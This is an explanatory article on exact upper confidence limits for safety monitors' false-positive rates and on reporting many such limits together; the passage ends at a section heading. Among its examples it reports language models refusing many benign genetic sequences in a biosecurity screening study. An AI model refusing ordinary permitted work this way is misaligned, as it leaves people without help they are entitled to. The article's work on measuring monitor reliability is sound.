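# Exact upper limits on a safety classifier's false-positive rate, and how to report many of them together

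## False-positive rates, cells and confidence limits

A safety classifier is a program that reads an AI model's traffic and raises an alarm when an item scores as harmful. Some classifiers read the user's prompt, some read the model's answer, and activation probes use the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. All of these are called monitors. Developers attach monitors to deployed models to block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but monitors sometimes flag harmless requests.

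A good monitor rarely flags harmless prompts, so a test on a thousand of them may produce two false alarms, or none. The evaluator then uses an upper confidence limit to say how high the true false-positive rate could still be. Evaluations usually report many such limits, one for each monitor on each dataset, and readers draw conclusions from several of them together. Whether the limits support those conclusions depends on what a single limit guarantees and on exactly what readers conclude.

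### The rate and its denominator

The false-positive rate (FPR) of a monitor is the probability that it flags an item drawn from a stated benign population. A test estimates it with a fraction: benign items that the monitor flagged, divided by all benign items in the test. Harmful items enter neither number. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, a study of guardrails that run on encrypted prompts, write it for a benign set $\mathcal{B}$ as

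$$\text{FPR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} (1 - a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the guardrail accepts prompt $i$ and 0 if it rejects it. In their test Llama Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, rejected 33 of 1,805 benign prompts, an observed rate of 1.83%.

A refusal rate differs from an FPR because the underlying model may refuse a request that no monitor flagged. Min and colleagues therefore record the guardrail's decision separately from the model's response. This distinction is harder to keep when a language model does the screening. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening for genetic sequences, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of benign sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%. An evaluator can count each refusal as a hazard call, which gives Sonnet 5 an FPR of at least 37.6%, or exclude refusals from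 both the numerator and the denominator. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected one benign sequence, citing invalid codes. The study still reports the model's hazard-driven FPR as zero, since the rejection was unrelated to hazard.

Figures from live traffic raise a related problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a monitoring system that Anthropic ran on production traffic, and give 0.05% once as a refusal rate and once as a flag rate. Production traffic mixes benign and harmful requests. If a share $h$ of it is harmful, then

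$$\text{flag rate} = (1-h) \times \text{FPR} + h \times \text{detection rate}$$

where the detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the system flags. The FPR can then be no higher than the flag rate divided by $1-h$. Where harmful requests are rare, a flag rate of 0.05% does mean an FPR of about 0.05% or less, but the two are equal only by coincidence.

The share of alarms that are false has yet another denominator, all alarms. A monitor with an FPR of 0.05% raises 500 false alarms on average in a million benign requests. At 0.38%, the production refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the previous generation of the system, the number would be 3,800. If the traffic also includes 100 harmful requests and the monitor at 0.05% catches 90 of them, it raises about 590 alarms, of which 85% are false. With 10,000 harmful requests and the same 90% detection rate, about 5%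 of alarms are false. The FPR is 0.05% in both cases. Someone who reads "FPR 0.05%" as "one alarm in 2,000 is a mistake" is using the wrong denominator and may understate the share of false alarms by a factor of more than a thousand.

Developers care about tenths of a percentage point because a difference of 0.1 points, only one prompt in a test of 1,000, means a thousand interrupted users in a million. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that watch for misbehaviour, calls the FPR the false alarm rate and adds that too many alarms can overwhelm the people who have to review them.

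### Why evaluators split the test into cells

A monitor's FPR depends on the population it is measured on, and can differ greatly between populations that look alike. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an FPR of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a harder set. "The FPR on chemistry" would therefore be meaningless without the name of the set.

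Evaluators therefore count false alarms separately for each kind of benign input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) test probes for cyberattack requests on four separate benign populations: short prompts on ordinary subjects, short prompts that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations that resemble attacks, and long inputs from random traffic. A cell is one combination of monitor, dataset and setting, with its own count of false alarms. The benign results of Min and colleagues form a small table of cells covering AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and OR-Bench, a set designed to provoke needless refusals.

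| Guardrail | AlpacaEval (805 prompts) | OR-Bench (1,000 prompts) | Both (1,805 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 11 (1.37%) | 22 (2.20%) | 33 (1.83%) |
| JBShield-D | 1 (0.12%) | 0 (0.00%) | 1 (0.06%) |
| GradSafe-Zero | 1 (0.12%) | 2 (0.20%) | 3 (0.17%) |

The last column pools the two datasets. Its figure for Llama Guard lies between the two cell rates and describes neither population.

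### The binomial model

A count of false alarms supports a confidence limit only if the evaluator knows how such counts vary by chance. The standard model is the binomial distribution, which also governs the number of heads in a fixed number of coin tosses. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, set out what an audit has to satisfy before the model applies. Their subject is the detection of AI-written text, but the conditions carry over to any monitor:

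- The evaluator fixes the number of test items before seeing any result.
- The classifier is frozen, along with its threshold (the score above which it raises an alarm) and all preprocessing.
- The items are independent draws from one population, and nobody used them to build the classifier.
- If the scoring involves chance, each item gets its own independent randomness from the same source.

With $n$ items and a true rate $p$, the number of false alarms $K$ then follows

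$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If a monitor has a true FPR of 0.1% and is tested on 1,000 prompts, the formula gives a 37% chance of no alarms, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. Evaluators testing the same monitor on fresh samples could honestly report observed rates of 0%, 0.1% and 0.2%.

Independence is the condition that prompt collections violate most easily. Mandap and colleagues warn about shared authorship and prompt lineage. Suppose that 1,000 prompts are 100 templates with ten light rewordings each, and that the monitor treats all rewordings of a template alike. The test then contains only 100 independent draws. A monitor with a true FPR of 1% would raise no alarms in 37% of such audits, compared with about one in 23,000 audits that use 1,000 independent prompts. An evaluator who puts $n = 1{,}000$ into the formula will get an upper limit that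 is far too low.

A fixed $n$ matters because stopping when the count looks good changes the distribution of the count. Thresholds need similar care. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs on validation data and report errors on separate test sets. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated some of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations, so the 0.1% is a setting of the classifier, and reporting it as a measurement would be a mistake.

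Even a flawless binomial audit applies only to the population it sampled. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which measures how often a checking layer releases wrong outputs, defines its error probability for the benchmark's task-generation process and does not treat it as a deployment rate. The scoring rule is also part of the definition. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rule determines which event the evaluator counts, so a stricter judge produces a different rate from the same model. For false alarms, the equivalent choice is who labels a prompt benign. If a few harmful prompts are labeled benign, correct alarms on them will count as mistakes.

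### What a 95% upper limit guarantees

From the count the evaluator computes an upper limit $U$. The usual choice for rare alarms is the exact limit of Clopper and Pearson, which comes directly from the binomial distribution with no normal approximation. It has an error allowance α, the largest permitted probability that the procedure yields a limit below the true rate. With α at 5%, the guarantee is

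$$P(U \ge p) \ge 95\% \quad \text{for every possible true rate } p$$

In this expression, $p$ is fixed but unknown, while $U$ varies because a new audit would draw new prompts and get a new count. The procedure's coverage is the probability, over repeated audits, that $U$ is at or above $p$. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, recall that Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals, stressed that coverage is a property of a long sequence of intervals from valid models, not of any single interval. Here, a model is valid only if all the conditions of the binomial model hold.

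The 95% guarantee applies to the procedure over repeated audits, so it doesn't imply that a particular monitor's rate has a 95% probability of lying below its limit. With no alarms in 1,000 prompts the exact limit is about 0.30%, and with one or more alarms it is above 0.4%. If a developer's monitors all have a true FPR of 0.4%, about 1.8% of audits will end without an alarm, and only those audits will give a limit below the true rate. The procedure is then right 98.2% of the time, which more than meets its guarantee, but the 0.30% limit is wrong every time it occurs. If the monitors all have a true FPR of 0.1% instead, the 0.30% limit is right every time.

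*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the error to confusing what holds before the audit with what holds after it. Before the audit, the limit has a known chance of ending up on the right side of the true rate. Once the count is in, the limit is either on the right side or it isn't, and the theory assigns no probability to which. Giving a probability for one particular rate requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from further assumptions about which rates are plausible. In the imaginary case above, those assumptions would come from the developer's track record. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misreadings of confidence intervals in every group that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

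The limit also does not predict the next count. A monitor that raised no alarms in one audit may well raise some in the next, even if neither the monitor nor the traffic has changed.

### Four monitors and five kinds of traffic

This example shows what happens when an evaluator has many limits to report. The evaluator tests four monitors, A to D, on five kinds of benign traffic: everyday chat, programming, medicine, chemistry and long documents. The evaluator draws 1,000 prompts of each kind independently, and the monitors and their thresholds stay fixed. This gives 20 cells, each with its own count of false alarms out of 1,000 and exact upper limit.

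All four monitors run on the same 5,000 prompts, so the test produces 20,000 decisions. The binomial model still holds within each cell. Different monitors' counts for the same kind of traffic may be related, because a harmless chemistry question about explosives could set off all four at once. Counts for different kinds of traffic are independent because they come from separate draws.

The 95% coverage of a cellwise limit applies only to its own cell, so each limit in a table of 20 has its own 5% allowance for error. Simultaneous limits are all correct together with the stated probability. If the evaluator repeated the whole audit many times, then in at least 95% of the repetitions every limit in the set would be at or above its true rate. The cells that a set of simultaneous limits covers are called its family. A reader needs to know whether the family is, for example, all 20 cells, the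 five cells of one monitor, or the four cells of one kind of traffic. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses simultaneous limits for missed-attack rates. It computes an exact upper limit for each candidate guardrail prompt and divides the error allowance among the candidates (a Bonferroni adjustment) so that all the limits hold together.

From the table of 20 cells, an evaluator may want to make statements such as these:

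- About one cell: "Monitor B flags at most 0.5% of benign chemistry prompts."
- About all the limits together: "All 20 limits in this table are correct."
- About a common ceiling: "No monitor flags more than 1% of any of the five kinds of benign traffic."
- About the whole system: "With all four monitors switched on, at most 1% of benign programming prompts set off at least one of them." *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), which generates rules for the network monitor Suricata, reports a rate of this type. It counts a benign traffic recording once if any rule in the set fires.
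- About average traffic: "On our users' mix of requests, monitor B flags at most 0.3% of benign prompts." The pooled column of Min and colleagues is an average too, although its weights are the sizes of the two datasets and no user's actual mix.
- About the best-looking cell: "Monitor C flags at most 0.3% of everyday chat, our best result." In the table of Min and colleagues the natural candidate would be JBShield-D on OR-Bench, with no rejections in 1,000 prompts. The evaluator picks such a cell after seeing the counts.

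## An audit with no false alarms: computing the exact limit

When a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags a human author, it can lead to a misconduct case against an innocent person. Mandap and colleagues give a rule for auditing such a detector when the target is a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The auditor runs the frozen detector on human-written documents not used to build it. If it flags none, the smallest sample that puts the 95% upper limit below 0.1% is 2,995 documents. They derive this number mathematically and do not test a detector.

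The audit is needed even if the developer has calibrated the detector on human documents. One calibration method in the same work compares each new document's score with the scores of known human documents. With 999 known documents, the detector can raise alarms while holding the false-alarm probability to 0.1%, but that probability is an average over all the sets of 999 documents the developer might have collected. A detector calibrated on an unlucky set can have a higher FPR, so the audit tests the specific detector the developer built.

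### Testing every candidate rate

The number 2,995 comes from a method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. For each possible true rate, the evaluator calculates the probability that a classifier with that rate would produce as few false alarms as the audit found. If that probability is 5% or less, the evaluator rejects the rate as too high. The upper limit is the boundary between the rejected rates and the rest.

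Suppose monitor B in the shared example raises no alarms on 1,000 chemistry prompts. If its true false-positive rate were 0.1%, 36.8% of such audits would end without an alarm. At 0.2%, 13.5% would. Both shares are above the 5% allowance, so the evaluator does not reject either rate. At 0.3%, the share is 4.96%, just under the allowance, so the evaluator rejects that rate. The upper limit is therefore slightly below 0.3%.

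For $k$ false alarms in $n$ items, the limit $U$ is the rate that solves

$$P(X \le k;\, n, U) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

where $X$ is a binomial count from $n$ items with rate $U$. As $U$ rises from 0 to 1, the left side falls continuously from 1 to 0, so there is exactly one solution whenever $k$ is smaller than $n$. If the monitor flags every item, the limit is 100%.

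With no false alarms, the sum has a single term, and the equation becomes $(1-U)^n = \alpha$. Its solution is

$$U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 prompts and α at 5%, this gives 0.299%. To find the size of the AI-text audit, set $U$ below 0.001 and solve for $n$:

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.23$$

The next whole number is 2,995.

With one or more alarms, the equation usually has no such simple solution, but statistical software can solve it through the beta distribution. To see the connection, imagine drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each item and counting an alarm whenever the number falls below $p$. There are at most $k$ alarms exactly when the number in place $k+1$, counting from the smallest, is at or above $p$. That number follows a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, so the limit is one of its quantiles:

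$$U = \text{Beta}^{-1}(1-\alpha;\; k+1,\; n-k)$$

Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, computes this limit with `qbeta(0.95, k+1, n-k)` in R and `BETAINV` with the same three arguments in Excel. Readers can check their code against his example, in which 12 events in 1,600 trials give a limit of 1.212%. A common mistake is to enter $k$ instead of $k+1$, which makes the limit too low.

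### Why the limit covers the true rate

The proof of coverage takes only a few lines. Fix the true rate $p$ and write $U(K)$ for the limit that a count $K$ produces. The limit is wrong when $U(K) < p$. The probability of a count of $K$ or lower equals α at the rate $U(K)$ and falls as the rate rises, so $U(K) < p$ means the same as $P(X \le K;\, n, p) < \alpha$. Let $k^*$ be the largest count that satisfies this inequality. The limit is then wrong exactly when the audit gives $k^*$ alarms or fewer, and

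$$P(U(K) < p) = P(K \le k^*) < \alpha$$

If no count satisfies the inequality, the limit cannot be wrong at that rate. The proof uses no approximation and holds for every sample size and true rate.

Coverage is usually higher than 95% because false alarms come in whole numbers. With 1,000 prompts, the method's three lowest limits are 0.299%, 0.47% and 0.63%, for zero, one and two alarms. If the true rate is 0.2%, every possible limit lies above it, so coverage is 100%. If the true rate is just above 0.299%, the limit is too low whenever no alarm occurs, which happens in 5% of audits. As the true rate rises, an audit without alarms becomes less likely, and coverage climbs to 99.1% just before the rate reaches 0.47%. Just above 0.47%, an audit with one alarm also gives a limit that is too low, and coverage drops back to 95%.

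Scholz plots this saw-tooth pattern and uses it to explain the word "exact". The lowest coverage over all possible rates is exactly the stated 95%. Coverage at most rates is higher, so statisticians call the method conservative.

### The rule of three and the size of an audit

Because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, the limit for an audit with no false alarms is close to $3/n$. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this shortcut in medicine in 1983, and it became known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided there were more than 30 patients. The shortcut always gives a slightly higher limit than the exact formula, so it is conservative. For example, *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) counts errors over 60 repetitions of a simulation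 and gives an exact limit of 4.87% for a zero count, while the rule of three gives 5%.

Similar constants exist for audits with false alarms. The second column below shows the value that $n \times U$ approaches in large samples. Dividing this value by the number of prompts gives a good approximation to the upper limit.

| False alarms | $n \times U$ | Limit for 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a limit below 1% | Prompts needed for a limit below 0.1% |
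|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.30% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.47% | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.63% | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.77% | 773 | 7,752 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 0.91% | 913 | 9,151 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 1.05% | 1,049 | 10,511 |

A single cell of the shared example can therefore support a ceiling of 1% if it has at most four false alarms, and 0.5% if it has at most one. It cannot support a ceiling of 0.1%, because even with no false alarms in 1,000 prompts the upper limit is about 0.3%. Kaur gets the same 299 prompts for a 1% rate of harmful outputs, assuming the prompts are approximately independent.

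The smallest audit that could succeed is often a poor plan. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the ceiling in the AI-text audit, would raise no alarms on 2,995 documents only 22% of the time. One alarm would raise the upper limit to 0.158%, and the auditor would have to report that the audit did not show a rate below 0.1%. An audit of 10,511 documents can succeed with up to five alarms, and the same detector would pass it 57% of the time. If the true FPR is 0.01%, the 2,995-document audit succeeds 74% of the time. The auditor therefore needs a rough estimate of the detector's FPR before choosing $n$, perhaps from development data. These sample sizes apply to one cell, and statements about many cells at once can require more documents.

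Some people avoid reporting a rate of zero by assuming that the next prompt would have been a false alarm, which gives an estimate of $1/(n+1)$, or about 0.1% for 1,000 prompts. Scholz calculates that this estimate, used as an upper limit, has a confidence of only about 63%.

### One-sided limits and two-sided intervals

The limit above allows a 5% chance that it falls below the true rate. Many programs instead report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance that the upper end is too low and a 2.5% chance that the lower end is too high. For a count of zero, the upper end is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, the formula that *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses for comparisons between language models. For an audit with no alarms in 1,000 prompts, this formula gives an upper limit of 0.368%, and the one-sided formula gives 0.299%.

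Both figures are correct, but they have different confidence levels. The upper end of the two-sided interval, taken alone, is a one-sided limit at 97.5% confidence. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a page from a statistics software manual, makes the same point about zero counts, where the lower end is zero and cannot be too high. Using the two-sided interval for the AI-text audit would require 3,688 documents instead of 2,995.

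One paper can use both conventions. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), a protocol for evaluating systems whose own behaviour determines the test data, reports zero events out of 20 for two different measures. It gives a two-sided interval ending at 16.8% for the first and a one-sided limit of 13.9% for the second. Both are clearly labelled, but without the labels a reader would probably conclude that the system did better on the second measure. For a claim of the form "the FPR is at most $U$", the one-sided limit is the natural choice, as long as the evaluator chooses it before seeing the count and uses it for every cell.

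### Methods that give a limit of zero

The best-known alternative to the exact method is the Wald limit, which uses a normal approximation around the observed rate $\hat{p} = k/n$:

$$\hat{p} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

When there are no alarms, $\hat{p}$ is zero and so is the whole expression. The evaluator would have to report with 95% confidence that the monitor never raises a false alarm. Raising the confidence level only increases the multiplier, so the result is still zero.

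The ordinary bootstrap fails in the same way. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the items in the test. If no item set off an alarm, no new sample will contain one either, so the interval has zero width. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of how much reasoning effort language models spend, uses a bootstrap for its main intervals but does not treat a zero-width interval as an upper limit on a population rate. It reports the raw counts next to such results.

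Tamano (2026), in *First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue*, a paper on clinical trials, tested these methods on 20,000 simulated samples of 1,000 observations each. The true event rate was 0.05%, or half an event per sample on average. No event occurred in 60.5% of the samples, and there the Wald and bootstrap limits were zero, so both methods covered the true rate in only 39.5% of samples. Four other methods, which keep a positive limit when the count is zero, covered it in every sample. The simulation shows how Wald and bootstrap limits fail when events are rare, as false alarms are for a good monitor. It doesn't show which method gives the shortest valid limits, because the methods did not all use the same confidence level.

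The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compared the coverage of several intervals for classifier metrics. The Wald interval and the basic bootstrap performed worst, although practitioners use them most. The exact interval's coverage never fell below 95%.

### The case for shorter limits

Critics of the exact method say it requires more data than is needed for 95% confidence. In *Approximate is better than “exact” for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, Agresti and Coull (1998) found that exact intervals tend to have too much coverage and Wald intervals too little. They favoured Edwin Wilson's interval, which also uses a normal approximation but calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. Its coverage stays close to 95% even in very small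 samples. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) recommended Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval for small samples. For larger ones they recommended the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds a few imaginary alarms and non-alarms to the data before applying the Wald formula.

Jeffreys limits are Bayesian and start from a standard prior that gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The mid-P method stays closer to Clopper and Pearson's, but includes only half the probability of the observed count when it tests a candidate rate. In the AI-text audit, mid-P would reduce the number of documents required from 2,995 to 2,302. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives general formulas for such reductions in both interval length and sample size.

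These savings come with lower coverage at low counts. The table applies the one-sided 95% version of each method to an audit with no alarms in 1,000 prompts. The last column gives each method's coverage when the true rate is just above the limit shown. At that rate, every audit without alarms produces a limit that is too low.

| Method | Limit for 0 of 1,000 | Coverage just above that limit |
|---|---|---|
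| Agresti–Coull | 0.326% | 96.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0.299% | 95.0% |
| Wilson | 0.270% | 93.3% |
| Mid-P | 0.230% | 90.0% |
| Jeffreys | 0.192% | 85.3% |
| Wald | 0% | near 0% |

Agresti–Coull gives a higher limit than the exact method here. The methods with lower limits have coverage near 95% when averaged across possible true rates, but they cover some rates too often and others too rarely. A developer's monitor has only one true rate on a given population, and it may be one that these methods cover too rarely.

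The favourable results for Wilson and Jeffreys also come mainly from two-sided intervals. In those, a lower end that is rarely too high can offset an upper end that is too low at some rates. A one-sided limit has no second end to do this. Tony Cai showed in 2005 that Wilson's method has a systematic coverage bias when used one-sided. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) attributes the difficulty to the skewed distribution of the observed proportion.

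Scholz knew of the criticism but kept the exact method for rare events such as accidents and defects, and regarded the extra coverage as a bonus. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, note that the traditional definition of a confidence interval requires at least the stated coverage at every possible rate. Publishing an upper limit on a monitor's FPR implies that guarantee, and the exact limit meets it with a moderate number of extra prompts. Wilson or mid-P limits are reasonable for comparing versions of a monitor during development, when an occasional limit that is slightly too low does little harm.

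A Bayesian evaluator may reply that the goal should be a sensible probability statement about this particular monitor, not coverage. At a count of zero, that statement depends heavily on the prior. For 1,000 prompts, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of 0.299%, the same as the exact limit to three decimals, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.192%, even though both priors have a reputation for being uninformative. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) notes such conflicts and recommends priors that contain real information about the event. For a monitor, that information could come from the developer's track record. The evaluator would then have to publish the prior along with the limit, since readers who don't share the prior have no reason to accept the result.

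### Stopping rules and labels

All the limits above assume a binomial count, and an auditor can break that assumption without noticing. Suppose an auditor plans for 2,995 documents, gets one false alarm, and continues to 4,742, where the table allows one alarm. A detector with a true FPR of exactly 0.1% would pass this two-stage audit 7.6% of the time, more than the 5% error allowance the auditor still reports. Audits that may stop or continue depending on the results need a sequential method.

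Labelling errors raise the limit more when the monitor flags the mislabelled items. If 20 of 1,000 prompts labelled benign are actually harmful and the monitor flags none of the 1,000, the audit has only 980 benign prompts, and the limit rises from 0.299% to 0.305%. If the monitor correctly flags five harmful prompts that were labelled benign, and nothing else, those flags count as false alarms and the limit rises to 1.05%. The AI-text audit has the same weakness, because a "human" document may contain passages that its author took from a chatbot.

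Rechecking the labels of only the flagged prompts introduces its own bias. Many prompts are borderline, and a reviewer who sees only the flagged ones can remove false alarms from the count but can't add any, so the limit can only fall. If the reviewer relabels four of five flagged prompts as harmful, the limit falls from 1.05% to about 0.48%, though some of those corrections may be right. It is safer to have people check the labels of all test items before the monitor scores any of them. If that costs too much, the evaluator can publish the limits under both the original and the revised labels.

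### Which items count as independent

Related prompts are a bigger problem than mislabelled ones, because they can cut the effective sample size by a factor of ten while the count of alarms stays at zero. *The Price of Thinking* sends the same 30 problems to a model several times, then averages the results within each problem so that it doesn't count 150 calls as 150 independent problems. If an evaluator saw no alarms in 150 such calls, using 150 as the sample size would give a limit of 1.98%, while using 30 would give 9.5%.

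The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of 100 templates with ten rewordings each. Let $q$ be the probability that a new template sets off at least one alarm in its ten rewordings. The share of a template's rewordings that are flagged is zero if there is no alarm and at most 1 otherwise, so the FPR over all prompts is at most $q$. The 100 templates are independent draws and none produced an alarm, so the exact limit for $q$ is 2.95%, which is also a valid limit for the FPR. If the evaluator had counted all 1,000 prompts as independent, the reported limit would have been 0.299%.

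The true uncertainty may lie between the two figures, since a monitor may respond differently to two rewordings of one template. Survey statisticians describe this with an intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if the items in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always behave identically. With groups of $m$ items, the effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

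If ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 prompts count as about 526 independent ones, and the limit is about 0.57%. But ρ can't be estimated from an audit without alarms, because every group shows the same result. An evaluator who wants to use a denominator above 100 needs evidence about ρ from elsewhere. They could, for example, estimate it at a lower alarm threshold, where the monitor flags more prompts, but they would have to assume that the correlation is similar at the real threshold.

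If the monitor does raise some alarms, the evaluator can avoid the problem by picking one rewording at random from each template before scoring. The binomial model then applies to the 100 chosen prompts, provided the templates are independent. This discards the other 900 rewordings, but they may have added very little because they come from the same templates.

Zhu and Chang had to choose between denominators in their evaluation. Their protocol looks for faults in a simulated policy with 24 components, each observed under three levels of demand. Of the 72 resulting combinations, 54 had enough data for a comparison, and these covered 20 components. In a test without planted faults, the protocol never reported a stable fault signal. That result can be counted as 0 of 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%, or as 0 of 54 combinations, which gives 5.4%.

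Before the test, Zhu and Chang fixed the component as the unit and set a tolerance of 20%, and they present the 5.4% only as a description. With a tolerance of 10%, the choice of unit would have decided whether the system passed. The smaller denominator, which counts components, is the defensible one. The three versions of a component, one for each demand level, share the same part of the policy's task, and a result of zero false alarms doesn't show how strongly their errors are related. There is some case for the larger denominator, because the simulator refits the policy at each demand level and the versions may differ.

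Even the 13.9% limit relies on treating 20 components as random draws from a larger population, which is a stretch because they are fixed parts of one simulated system. Zhu and Chang therefore restrict the claim and rule out any guarantee for new kinds of components. The same question arises whenever an evaluator tests a monitor on a finished benchmark. The limit applies to the process that produced the prompts, so if the prompts came from a short list of topics, the number of topics may matter more than the number of prompts.

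In the shared example, the denominator is 1,000 for every cell because the prompts are independent draws. If none of the four monitors flags a chemistry prompt, the evaluator can report a limit of 0.299% for each monitor. Using all 4,000 decisions as the denominator would give 0.075%, but the monitors are run on the same 1,000 prompts, and if they tend to make the same mistakes, the other 3,000 decisions add almost no information.

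## Two error rates certified together: adjusted limits and their price

Factories that inspect semiconductor surfaces sometimes use software to sharpen blurred microscope images before a defect detector examines them. The software can smooth away a real defect or add detail that the detector mistakes for one. In *SafeRestore*, Yang and Wang (2026) compute an exact upper limit on the rate of each error, so their audit is a family of two cells.

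For each image, the system chooses among the raw picture and five restored versions, then either returns its choice automatically or sends the case to a person. Evidence loss occurs when the detector finds less than 25% of a defect's pixels, and its rate is calculated over only the returned images that contain a defect. Excess activation occurs when the detector marks more than 0.2% of the defect-free pixels, and its rate is calculated over all returned images. The system passes if the upper limits on both rates are at most 15%. Yang and Wang set a joint error allowance of 10% and give each limit half of it, so each is a one-sided 95% limit.

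They trained the system five times with different random seeds. Two runs failed before certification because no threshold met the minimum requirements on the tuning data. The other three gave these results:

| Run | Error rate | Incidents | Limit, Bonferroni (5% each) | Limit, Šidák (5.13% each) | Limit, no split (10% each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | Evidence loss | 20 of 169 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 15.7% |
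| 207 | Excess activation | 21 of 182 | 16.2% | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| 211 | Evidence loss | 14 of 158 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| 211 | Excess activation | 12 of 169 | 11.3% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| 223 | Evidence loss | 1 of 123 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 223 | Excess activation | 15 of 133 | 16.8% | 16.8% | 15.6% |

Only run 211 passed. Yang and Wang added the last two columns to check whether the split had caused the failures. With no split, each limit gets the full 10%, which is the most any sharper adjustment could recover. The larger limit falls by one percentage point in run 207 and by 1.2 points in run 223, but both stay above 15%, so the split did not cause either failure. Replacing the exact limits with Wilson's makes even less difference.

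With 169 images, the evidence-loss limit meets the target if there are at most 17 incidents with the split, or at most 18 without it. Run 207 had 20 incidents, so it misses the target either way.

Too little data was a bigger obstacle in Yang and Wang's second dataset, which left only 13 defective images for certification. Even with no incidents, 13 images give a limit of 20.6% with the split and 16.2% without it. A target of 15% requires at least 19 images with the split and 15 without it.

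### Why dividing the allowance works

Suppose a family has $m$ cells, and the limit $U_j$ for cell $j$ has its own error allowance $\alpha_j$. Over repeated audits, the average number of wrong limits per audit is the sum of the cells' error probabilities. The share of audits with at least one wrong limit can't exceed this average, because each of those audits adds one or more to the total. Therefore

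$$P(\text{at least one } U_j < p_j) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(U_j < p_j) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j = \alpha$$

The first step is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. The Bonferroni adjustment sets every $\alpha_j$ to $\alpha/m$. Hemerik (2026) builds simultaneous confidence intervals the same way in *Multiple Testing*, an introduction to the subject.

The averages add up whether or not the counts are related, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence between cells. This matters in the restoration audit, where every defective image that counts towards evidence loss also counts towards excess activation. Counts can overlap much more than this. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026), a paper on measuring how much a system reveals about the people in its data, computes exact limits for an error rate at many thresholds on the same data,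 where counts at neighbouring thresholds may be almost identical. The Bonferroni adjustment still holds, provided the evaluator fixes the list of thresholds without looking at the data.

Without an adjustment, a table of 20 limits with 5% allowances can contain one wrong limit on average. The chance that it contains at least one depends on how the errors cluster. If every true rate in the shared example were just above 0.299%, each limit would be wrong in 5% of audits. At least one limit would then be wrong in 64% of audits if the errors in all 20 cells were independent, but in only 23% if the four monitors always flagged the same prompts.

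*Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) measured this effect by simulating 40 cases whose true risk lay exactly on a decision threshold. It computed an ordinary 95% interval for each case. At least one interval missed the threshold in 18.9% of the simulations, compared with 87% for 40 independent intervals. A simultaneous band, designed for 20 successive looks at the data, missed in 0.4% to 0.5%. The study attributes this low rate to strong dependence, which a method valid under any dependence can't exploit.

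The guarantee also depends on counting every limit in the family. Yang and Wang's 10% error probability covers one trained system fixed in advance. They point out that if a factory could deploy any of the five systems that passed, the union bound would allow an error probability of up to 50%. For all ten limits to hold together at 10%, each would be allowed an error probability of 1%. The evidence-loss limit of run 211 would then rise from 13.5% to about 15.6%, and the one successful run would fail.

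### Šidák's level and monitors that share prompts
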